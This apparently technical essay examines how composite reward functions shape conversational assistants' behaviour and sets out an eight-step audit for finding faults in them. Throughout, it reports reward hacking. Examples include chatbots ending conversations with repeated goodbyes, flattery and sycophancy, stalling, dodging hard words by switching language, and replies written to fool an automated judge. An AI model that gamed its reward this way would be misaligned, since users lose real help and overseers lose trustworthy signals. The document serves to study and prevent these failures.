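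The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes writing style, especially length, as what models most commonly exploit. But the bias no longer always favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older one, DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 49.5 per cent of the time when that answer was concise and 83.7 per cent when it was verbose. The four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One of them picked it 81.2 per cent of the time when it was concise and 56.2 per cent when it was verbose.

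Clarifying questions are short, so a reward model that favours length would presumably favour a long guess over a brief question, even if no rater objected to being questioned. A reward model that favours brevity could favour the question. These are inferences, but they show why knowing the written reward isn't enough to predict how often an assistant will ask.

A designer can try to cancel a preference for length with an explicit charge for text, the closest relative of a turn penalty in single-reply training. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the reward

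R = reward model's score − λ × tokens/100

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the replies as intended. It also made the model sound more confident and answer fewer open factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice results held steady. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. Perhaps the model saved words by dropping its caveats. The training included a KL penalty, which didn't prevent the problem.

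### Simulators, raters and real users

Real users vary more than the rule-based simulators used to train many older agents, which should make a strategy learned on a simulator less reliable with people. But the variation sometimes helps. Qian and colleagues tested their assistants on a game of guessing what the user has in mind. The larger assistant scored 0.56 with simulated users and 0.78 with people, because people treated the game as cooperative and offered hints, while the simulator usually answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe".

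Training an assistant with more difficult simulated users doesn't necessarily prepare it for difficult people. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) kept the algorithm, reward and task fixed and changed only how much of each simulated user's reply reached the agent. Agents trained on incomplete replies did no better with users who gave incomplete replies than agents trained on complete ones. Asking more questions recovered little of the missing information.

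RLHF trains models on raters' judgements, which can also differ from users'. Before Google's live test of its animal guide, Cohen and colleagues had raters hold 200 conversations with each of ten versions. Google later deployed the version that did best with users, but raters had given it the lowest average rating, 5.17 on a scale from −3 to 7. The version raters scored highest, at 6.53, drew more complaints and less praise from users than the agent it was meant to improve on. Cohen and colleagues suspect that raters judge each reply on its immediate merits, whereas users may become bored and leave.

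### Composite rewards for whole conversations

The protection that single-reply scoring gives against turn penalties is disappearing, because researchers have started to train assistants on whole conversations. Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, scores a conversation as

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

where the tokens include everything the user reads or writes. The cap means that once a conversation has lost the full point, more text costs nothing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way solved 13.0 per cent of coding tasks in simulated conversations, up from 9.3, and 16.5 per cent of hard mathematics problems, up from 11.0. It also used less text.

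As a side effect, the assistant tended to ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues tested the coding version on a set of questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training. But it gave a direct answer to only 72 per cent of the clear ones, down from 90. Some participants in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

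Sun and colleagues' method, PPP, has a more elaborate reward:

R = task success + question score + preference score

The question score adds 0.05 if every question is easy for the user to answer. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would make them do extra work, such as looking through code. The preference score works similarly. For example, it subtracts 1 if the agent asks any question of a user who dislikes being questioned.

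The published training formula then limits the total to between 0 and 1, which changes the effective weights. A fully successful session scores 1 with or without the bonuses. A session that fails completely scores 0 no matter how many burdensome questions the agent asked, so the penalties deter such questions only when the agent achieves at least partial success. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

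In preliminary tests without bonuses or penalties for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, about half of them good. With penalties it asked 0.81. Adding a small bonus raised this to 1.10, of which 93 per cent were good. The penalties and bonus therefore changed how much work the agent handed to the user. In 300 sessions with 33 programmers, people gave the final agent an overall score of 3.75, against 3.45 for the model it started from. It asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, and people considered the number about right in 79 per cent. Some complained of excessive or generic questions, and of loops when they couldn't supply a detail.

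UserRL rewards progress at each turn in several simulated tasks, such as booking a trip or working out a hidden rule. It has no explicit turn penalty, but Qian and colleagues compared a plain sum of the turn rewards with a discounted one,

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which favours early progress. For the larger model, discounting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.57. It didn't make the assistant give up sooner. The last turn that earned any reward came after 6.6 turns on average, compared with 6.2 for the plain sum. This fits the earlier calculation that a discount shrinks a late reward but never makes it worth less than nothing.

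One of UserRL's five training tasks rewards the assistant for changing the user's mind, so persuasion is intended in that task. Qian and colleagues don't test whether the assistant also becomes more persuasive when nobody has asked it to be.

Baldo and colleagues trained their counsellor on exchanges of up to four replies, scoring each reply with the reward model and averaging the scores. They had expected that the reward model might penalise repeated habits once its input included the earlier conversation. The benchmark score still rose and fell, and the stacked questions came back. Performance held up better when they added a second reward term, in which a language model checked for unwanted habits during training and subtracted 0.5 points for each one it found.

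### Why Google's agent asked more and Meta's asked less

Google and Meta both rewarded signs of satisfaction, but Google's animal guide ended more of its turns with a question, while Meta's chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. A plausible explanation, which neither paper offers, is that the two rewards placed the positive signal at different points in the conversation and treated later turns differently.

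Google's agent learned to maximise a discounted total of mostly positive ratings, so a question that kept the conversation going could earn credit for the sentences that followed. Meta's reward model predicted the chance that a user would give a reply a heart, which users often did as they were leaving. The model saw up to ten earlier turns but scored only the current reply, so a question got no credit for leading to a later reply that earned a heart. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user was having a bad day, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offered a list of resources and dropped the follow-up question.

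Meta's result could reverse if a reply's score also counted the replies that follow it. An average reply had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a heart, and a reply with "bye" about 0.2 per cent. Suppose that a follow-up question has only a 0.05 per cent chance but leads to two more average replies. The goodbye scores higher if each reply is scored alone, but counting the later replies in full raises the question's score to 0.25, above the goodbye's 0.2.

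Google's control agent gives this explanation some support. It learned from the same ratings but chose the best sentence for the current turn, and it asked fewer questions than the deployed version. Comparing the two companies gives much weaker evidence, because they used different models for different tasks, and Google's agent picked from ready-made sentences that included many questions.

Single-reply scoring doesn't always discourage questions. Baldo and colleagues' counsellor learned to ask several at once when trained on such a reward, presumably because the psychologists preferred replies with questions. Chai's reward model also scored single replies, but the score predicted whether the user would continue, so it took later turns into account, and conversations became longer. To predict the effect on questions, a designer would need to know how the reward scores a question itself and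 whether it reflects what happens afterwards.

Adding up ratings can also favour different sentences than averaging them does. In the earlier example on Google's scale, a sentence rated 1 that led to two rated 5 had a higher total than a perfect closing sentence rated 7. The average of those three ratings is only 3.7, so averaging would favour the closing sentence. Baldo and colleagues and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* both use averages, so their rewards shouldn't favour conversations just for being longer, as Google's did. They may instead discourage a useful question that users rate below the rest of the conversation.

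### What the older findings predict

The older findings lead to predictions only under certain conditions:

| | Older finding | Prediction for assistants | Condition it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early closing | A turn penalty can make an immediate goodbye the best policy when success is unlikely. The evidence is mostly calculation. | Assistants will abandon hard requests or guess at them more often as each extra turn costs more. | The reward adds up costs over the conversation, and the assistant can end it or commit to an answer. | Well-trained assistants abandon hard requests equally often at penalties on either side of the calculated threshold. |
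| Role adoption | Walker's email agent learned to lead because its reward favoured accurate speech recognition. | Changing the weights will change who asks, proposes and decides. | The starting model can play several roles, and the reward separates them. | Counts of these moves stay the same when the weights change, or follow only the prompt. |
| Steering | Agents rewarded for conversation length or a good price learned to stall or insist. | Assistants will choose moves that produce the user reactions their reward counts, including moves that don't help the user. | The user's reactions are predictable, and no other term makes the tactic too costly. | Stronger training on those reactions produces no more such moves than training on ratings shuffled at random. |

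Role adoption has the most support from language models so far. In a direct example, the mathematics tutor gave away fewer answers as the penalty for doing so rose, and PPP's question penalties had a similar effect. Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated approval supports the prediction about steering. Meta's goodbyes show that an assistant can learn to end conversations too soon, but the reward that produced them had no turn penalty, so the table's prediction about early closing remains largely untested.

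### Habits that were there before

Even when a prediction is correct, the behavior might have another cause. In separate studies of open models, Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. Answering too early and acting as an adviser could also precede preference training, since the text a model learns from contains many confident answers and plenty of advice. On this view, the older agents are a poor guide because their habits came from the reward, while an assistant's habits come mainly from that text.

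Habits learned from text before reward training can't explain every case. The counsellor's replies almost never began with "Okay" before training with the reward model, and Lamparth and colleagues' model became overconfident only when they penalised length. The explanation is more plausible for flattery, which a language model can pick up from ordinary text. Earlier habits and the reward can also both contribute, because under a KL penalty a habit that is already common needs only a small reward to spread.

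A controlled test would start from two versions of the same model, one saved before preference training and one after. Researchers would train copies of each under every combination of three scoring rules (the current reply alone, the sum over the conversation, and the average over its turns) and three sizes of turn penalty, including zero. Each of the 18 conditions would need several training runs. The prompts, the KL penalty, the amount of training and the other reward terms would stay the same. Further runs could vary the weight on satisfaction.

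According to the calculations, a larger turn penalty in this test should make the assistant give up or guess more often on hard requests only if rewards are summed over the conversation. If each reply is scored separately, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every reply, so it should have no effect. It should also have no effect if rewards are averaged over turns, because subtracting 1 from every turn lowers every conversation's average by 1.

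Researchers would count goodbyes, guesses, questions and proposals before and after training, first with simulated users and then with people. If the amount of flattery depended on the starting version and hardly changed with the weight on satisfaction, the data would be the better explanation. If copies of the same starting version behaved differently when trained with different weights, the reward would be at least partly responsible.

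## How to audit a reward with several terms

The controlled test with 18 training conditions would be expensive, but a designer can find many faults in a composite reward without training anything. The audit below starts with arithmetic and a sample of conversations, moves on to trial training runs, and ends with checks involving real users. Researchers have used most of these checks separately, but no published study seems to have tested the whole sequence.

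### Step 1: list every term

The written reward formula often leaves out things that affect what the policy learns. The designer should list them all from the training code, because summaries also tend to omit details.

| Implicit term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | Shrinks later rewards, and later penalties too |
| Turn cap | Ends the conversation, often as a failure, whatever the agent was doing |
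| KL penalty | Charges for replies that the starting model would seldom write |
| Limits on the total | Cancel any bonus or penalty beyond the limit, as in Sun and colleagues' coding agent |
| Normalisation | Rescales the scores before training uses them |
| Prompt mix | Determines how often each term applies |

Meta's chatbot shows how much the prompt mix can matter. Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own prompts: instructions and reasoning questions for the helpfulness model, adversarial requests for the safety model, and messages from real users for the hearts model. If each model scored only replies to its own prompts, as this description suggests, training never added the three scores together for a single reply.

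The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one. On a prompt from the hearts set, a helpfulness weight of 0.7 would then not have affected whether a goodbye beat a useful reply. Only the KL penalty and the training on other prompts would have worked against the goodbye. This is an inference, but it shows why an auditor needs to know which terms apply to which conversations. A list of terms still doesn't show which replies a learned reward model scores highly, so that needs a separate check (step 7).

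### Step 2: calculate the break-even points

The designer can find the break-even point at which a reward starts to favour giving up, guessing or prolonging a conversation by setting the expected rewards of two behaviours equal and solving for the quantity of interest. For example, with a success bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1 per turn, an extra turn must raise the probability of success by 5 percentage points to break even. If a clarifying question typically raises it by only 3 percentage points, the reward discourages asking.

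The calculation depends on estimates of how often each behaviour succeeds, and these rates change as the agent learns. Designers should therefore repeat the calculation for the hardest requests, and for a weaker and a stronger agent. The result shows which behaviour the reward favours, but an agent may still fail to learn that behaviour.

### Step 3: score some bad policies

A scripted policy is a fixed way of behaving that needs no training. The auditor writes several that nobody would want, such as closing the conversation at once, asking a question every turn, flattering the user or repeating "bye". The auditor then runs them, along with a script that behaves well, against a user simulator and scores the conversations with the real reward code. If a bad script outscores the good one, training on that reward can push a model toward the bad behaviour.

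Suppose an assistant's conversations stop after at most 12 turns and its reward is

R = 5 × success − 0.5 × turns + sum of ratings

where a satisfaction model rates each turn from 0 to 1. The invented results below separate easy requests from hard ones.

| Script | Turns | Rating per turn | Success (easy / hard) | Reward, easy | Reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 4 | 0.6 | 90% / 30% | 4.9 | 1.9 |
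| Close at once | 1 | 0.5 | 0% / 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Question every turn | 12 | 0.4 | 0% / 0% | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Flatter | 6 | 0.9 | 30% / 10% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Repeat "bye" | 12 | 0.7 | 0% / 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

If four requests in five are easy, good conduct scores 4.3 on average, flattery 3.7 and repeated goodbyes 2.4, so the reward looks sound. On hard requests, however, both flattery and repeated goodbyes score higher than good conduct. An agent that could recognise hard requests would do best to help with the easy ones and flatter users who make hard ones, for an average of 4.5. The auditor should therefore compare the scripts separately for each kind of request. The auditor should also compare them for each kind of user, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat the vulnerable 2 per cent of users differently.

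Using the average rating instead of the sum removes the reward for prolonging the conversation. On hard requests, flattery drops to −1.6 and repeated goodbyes to −5.3. But good conduct now scores only 0.1, barely above the 0 for closing at once, and raising the turn penalty from 0.5 to 0.54 would make closing at once score higher. The auditor must rerun all the scripts after any change to the reward.

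Scripts can only test strategies that someone has thought of. Few people would have written a script that opens a counter-offer with "Deal", as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator did. A high-scoring script may also use a strategy that training would never reach, because the starting model hardly ever behaves that way. Including the KL penalty in the totals gives a fairer comparison.

### Step 4: measure the effective weights

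The total reward multiplies each term's score by a weight, so a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its score varies between the replies the policy might give. Suppose a reward puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on cheerfulness. Among replies to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and cheerfulness scores 1.0. Helpfulness then contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the spread of the total, while cheerfulness contributes 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30, which gives it more than four times the influence of helpfulness despite having less than half the weight.

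The weight on a learned reward model's score is easy to misread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these models learn from comparisons, so their ranking of replies is more trustworthy than the size of their scores. A weight of 0.7 on such a score means little until someone has measured how much the score varies.

The auditor collects several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and scores every term separately. Multiplying each term's standard deviation within a prompt by its coefficient gives the term's contribution. Differences between prompts shouldn't count, because the policy can't choose which prompt it gets. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula for the correlation between each term and the signal that training uses. When the terms are uncorrelated with each other, this correlation is the term's contribution divided by the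 standard deviation of the total. In this example, it is 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.97 for cheerfulness.

When the terms are related, the auditor also needs their covariance, which measures whether two scores rise and fall together. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that for a small training step

change in a term ≈ step size × covariance of that term with the total

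In the example, the covariance of helpfulness with the total is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × ρ × 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.007 + 0.03ρ, where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and cheerfulness. If ρ is below about −0.23, the covariance is negative, and training would make the assistant less helpful even though helpfulness has 70 per cent of the written weight. The covariance predicts only the effect of the next small training step, and its sign can change as the policy changes, so the auditor should repeat the measurement during training.

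### What normalisation does to the weights

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and GRPO gives each reply an advantage:

advantage = (reply's total − group's average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The division applies to the total, so it rescales helpfulness and cheerfulness by the same factor, and their contributions stay in the ratio 0.07 to 0.30.

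Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained a small Llama model to translate into readable Japanese. GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while translation accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Their method, MO-GRPO, divides each term by its own standard deviation before adding the terms with equal weights. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66.

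In a similar test with Chinese, 14.7 per cent of the model's outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. A heavy penalty for answering in the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2 per cent, so repairing the faulty term also worked once the researchers knew what to penalise.

The GDPO method (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each term separately but then applies the designer's weights, so helpfulness and cheerfulness in the example get their intended 0.7 and 0.3. It also keeps information that GRPO loses. Suppose a prompt has two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, and one reply earns neither. GRPO gives the other reply an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

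Normalising each term separately can magnify trivial differences. If four replies have politeness scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last reply gets almost the same politeness advantage as it would if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO gives a term more weight on prompts where it varies little. This effect matters mostly for scores on a continuous scale. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for GRPO, showing that prompts with little variation in reward produce noisier updates.

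Results with GDPO also conflict. Liu and colleagues found that it generally beat GRPO on both accuracy and length. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a length limit. The model's average accuracy was 33.3 per cent before training, 46.3 after training on a plain weighted sum, and 14.7 after GDPO, which kept almost every answer within the limit. A version without GDPO's final rescaling across the batch reached 45.4, so separate normalisation alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

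Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, normalises each term and then multiplies its weight by its standard deviation. The two operations cancel, so the terms have the same proportions as in the plain sum and only the overall size of the update differs. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the plain sum, but changes what GRPO divides it by to stop one widely varying term from determining the divisor. In the paper's example, a single term supplied 91 per cent of the variance. Both methods did better than a plain sum in their own papers' tests, but neither corrects a coefficient that gives cheerfulness too much influence.

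| Method | Helpfulness : cheerfulness in the example |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.07 : 0.30 |
| MO-GRPO | 1 : 1 |
| GDPO | 0.7 : 0.3 |
| DVAO | 0.07 : 0.30 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.07 : 0.30 |

These ratios follow from the formulas, apply to a single prompt, and don't account for overlap between terms. If two terms reward much the same thing, a weighted sum counts the shared part twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by transforming the terms so that they no longer overlapped. With initial weights of 1.0 for correct mathematics and 0.3 for good formatting, and a correlation of 0.98 between the terms, the correction changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01. The model then lost reward for good formatting, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With these initial weights, the formatting weight becomes negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55, so an auditor should check the signs of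 the weights after any such correction.

### Step 5: vary one term, then several

To find out how a term affects a trained agent, the designer has to train agents with different weights on that term, including zero, and keep everything else the same. Meta did this with its three weights on hearts.

Giving a quality more weight in the reward doesn't always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, formal descriptions of workflows. One language model scored 0.662 on syntax when syntax had 60 per cent of the weight, and 0.926 under another version of the reward. The suggested explanation is that the model's outputs already had similar syntax, so a reward dominated by syntax gave it little to learn from.

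A weight can also seem unimportant because the designer hasn't changed it enough. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Over-long answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. The researchers think the model maximises brevity under almost any weight because brevity is much easier to learn than correctness.

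Changes that pass these tests individually can still fail together, as OpenAI suspects happened with its April 2025 update. In the earlier hypothetical example, three changes each favoured flattery slightly, and adding any one of them to the old reward reveals no problem. Removing one change at a time from the new reward does reveal the problem, because flattery leads by 0.2 with all three changes and trails by 0.2 with any two. This removal test takes four training runs, compared with eight for every possible combination. It doesn't identify a single change as the cause, since removing any of the three stops the flattery.

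Such runs take a lot of computing time for large models. Han and colleagues used 256 H100 processors for one to two days in each round of training, so eight rounds would take roughly 2,000 to 4,000 processor-days. A smaller model takes less, but its results may not hold for a larger one. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them reduced accuracy. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only the plain weighted sum did.

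### Step 6: track behaviour as well as reward

A higher reward doesn't guarantee better behaviour. With three reward terms, Olaleye and colleagues' method earned 3.8 per cent more training reward than GDPO and did better in all seven pairs of runs, but was slightly less accurate on new problems. The auditor should therefore count what the agent does in the same test conversations before, during and after training.

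| Behaviour | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | Goodbyes while a request is still open | Counting the word "bye" includes proper goodbyes |
| Questions | Questions per turn, and how many answers the agent goes on to use | More questions can mean better help or stalling |
| Initiative | Share of new topics that the agent introduces | Talkative users lower it without any change in the agent |
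| Offers | Refused offers as a share of all offers | The raw number rises as conversations get longer |
| Success | Tasks solved, by a check that isn't part of the reward | Users may believe a task is done when it isn't |

Counts for a whole conversation don't show where it went wrong. Panagopoulos and colleagues designed two measures that a program can update after every turn of an interview. One estimates how much the agent could still learn about each topic. Its main ingredient is

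expected gain = (informative answers + 1) ÷ (questions asked + 2) × share still unknown

Suppose an interviewer has asked four times where a missing person was last seen, got one informative answer, and still lacks 40 per cent of what it needs. The expected gain from asking again is 2/6 × 0.4, or about 0.13. For a topic it hasn't raised, the expected gain is 1/2 × 1, or 0.5, so the interviewer should probably move on. The full measure also depends on how much the witness has already said about each topic, how important the topic is and whether another topic must come first.

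The second measure is the stalling index, which was used in the training experiment. It covers the last three turns and rises when the agent returns to a topic, gets an answer similar in meaning to the previous one and learns little. A value above 0.2 counts as stalling.

The test for similar meaning separates related answers from unrelated ones poorly. In the published formula, a program turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the running totals for a topic before and after the latest answer. Because the later total includes the earlier one, the two tend to be similar whatever the latest answer was. Two completely unrelated answers of equal weight score 0.85 for similarity, and identical ones score 1. The index therefore depends mostly on repetition and on how much the agent learned. It is still useful, but both measures need a list of topics to cover,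 so they suit medical intake better than open conversation.

### Step 7: look inside learned reward models

An auditor can look for a reward model's hidden preferences by changing a single feature of a good reply, such as by adding a compliment, a question or a farewell. If the score rises, the auditor adds a neutral sentence of the same length instead, to check whether length alone raised the score.

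An auditor can also look for clues in the training data. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins partly by checking whether replies that mentioned them scored higher than other replies to the same problem. An auditor can similarly check whether questions, apologies or agreement are more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones.

*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) built a substitute reward from interpretable features such as length, repetition and relevance, then trained models on it and checked whether scores from a learned reward model rose along with the substitute reward. If both rise, the features plausibly explain what the learned model rewards, although other features could produce the same pattern.

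A hidden preference can be hard to remove even after an audit finds it. Han and colleagues noticed that their hearts model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward refusals. Using a small safety classifier to filter such examples out of the training data barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. But that reward had its own adversarial prompts, so the hearts model may have been the only one scoring replies to ordinary user messages that called for a refusal.

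These methods find only features that someone thinks to test. A feature's effect on the reward may also depend on context. For example, a farewell may raise the reward only after the user has said thanks, so the auditor should make the same edits in several kinds of conversation.

### Step 8: check the results with users, and check again later

Raters and users may want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use, and raises the question of how well contractors' judgements represent what users want. The auditor can have both groups judge the same versions of an agent. If they rank the versions differently, as they did for Google's animal guide, the rater-based part of the reward needs attention.

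A trial with users can also mislead if it measures the same reactions the reward uses, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o partly did. A better trial would include an outcome the agent wasn't trained on, such as whether the user had to ask for the same thing again a week later.

Short-term reactions may be a poor guide to later outcomes even when the two are related. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. In their live test, the most heavily trained version raised the share of replies with hearts by only about 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds of their returning by only about 0.02 per cent. The rise in hearts is therefore almost no evidence that people will keep using the chatbot,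 let alone that it helped them.

Later outcomes take longer to collect and have many causes. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than reactions to a reply. Auditors could avoid modeling them by randomly assigning users to versions and following both groups for several weeks, but this delays the release and exposes some users to the suspect version.

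### Reweighting, constraints and conditions

If the audit finds a fault, the simplest remedy is to change the weights. Ultes and colleagues improved five of their six systems this way. The weights can also change during training. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a term's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls too low. On a set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 43.5 per cent with COVER and 35.8 per cent with fixed weights, although accuracy with COVER still fell from its peak.

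A constraint replaces the question of how much a behaviour should cost with a limit on how often it may happen. A designer could, for example, allow at most 1 per cent of conversations to end with an open request. In Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the penalty for breaking a limit adjusts itself during training. In its basic form, the rule is

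new penalty = old penalty + step size × (observed rate − permitted rate)

and the penalty can't fall below zero. If the agent closes too many conversations early, the penalty grows until the rate comes down. Girgis and colleagues normalise each term separately, because with ordinary GRPO a change in one penalty alters the divisor for the whole sum and disturbs the balance between all the other terms. Their method kept to its limits better than the alternatives in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, without losing task performance. They did not test it on conversations.

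Constraints can also limit how far training pushes up a reward model's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) treated each reward model as useful only up to a threshold, beyond which a higher score no longer means a better reply. They found that these thresholds shift when reward models are correlated, so a designer can't safely find each one separately.

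Finding the limits can take a lot of compute. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training agents several times without a KL penalty, comparing their scores with those of a better reward model, and choosing the most cautious limit. Moskovitz and colleagues search for the limits within a single run.

Adjustable penalties also share a weakness with weighted sums. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the policy that meets all the limits. Adjusting the weights during training doesn't help, because the agent still learns a policy for one particular sum. The proposed solution is to give the agent the current penalties as an input and keep updating them while the agent is in use.

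A condition makes one term count only when another reaches a certain level. Liu and colleagues did this by rewarding an answer for being short only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer, which had earned 1 point under the original reward, the same as a long correct one, then earned nothing. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
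|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy under both methods but also produced more over-long answers. It made the weights more predictable, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. After four failed attempts with variants of GDPO, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also recommends making side terms conditional on correctness. Those failures are weak evidence for the condition, because one of the four attempts ran out of memory and another was unstable.

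For a chat assistant, a designer could count hearts or ratings only when the user's request has been met. This would remove the reward for flattery without help in the scripted example, but it depends entirely on the check for success. If the check accepts a false claim that a booking went through, the assistant also gets the satisfaction reward. On requests where the assistant hardly ever succeeds, the conditional term gives it almost nothing to learn from. Making one term conditional on another also causes them to rise and fall together, as Olaleye and colleagues found in their experiments, so the auditor has to measure the effective weights again.

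Conditions seem best when one term should never make up for a lack of another. For example, friendliness should not make up for a wrong answer. Constraints suit behaviour that is acceptable at a low rate, such as wrong refusals. Reweighting is enough when the designer is willing to trade one quality for another.

### What an audit can miss

Test conversations can miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 conversations contain no premature goodbye, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. Tests can also miss rare kinds of user. A random sample of 100 users has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population.

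Training can then make unseen behaviour common. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that even if a proxy closely matches the true goal on an existing policy's behaviour, this places no limit on how bad outcomes could be in situations that policy never reaches. Han and colleagues' hearts model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots, but none of those had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation could not have predicted a chatbot that kept saying "Bye!"

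Automated judges also make errors. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations end prematurely, and a language model judge flags 90 per cent of these and, wrongly, 5 per cent of the rest. It flags about 5.9 per cent of all conversations, and only about 15 per cent of those ended prematurely. If the true rate doubles, the flagged share rises only to 6.7 per cent, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. People can estimate both error rates by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. They need to repeat this after training if a similar judge supplied part of the reward, because the agent may have learned to write replies that the judge misclassifies.
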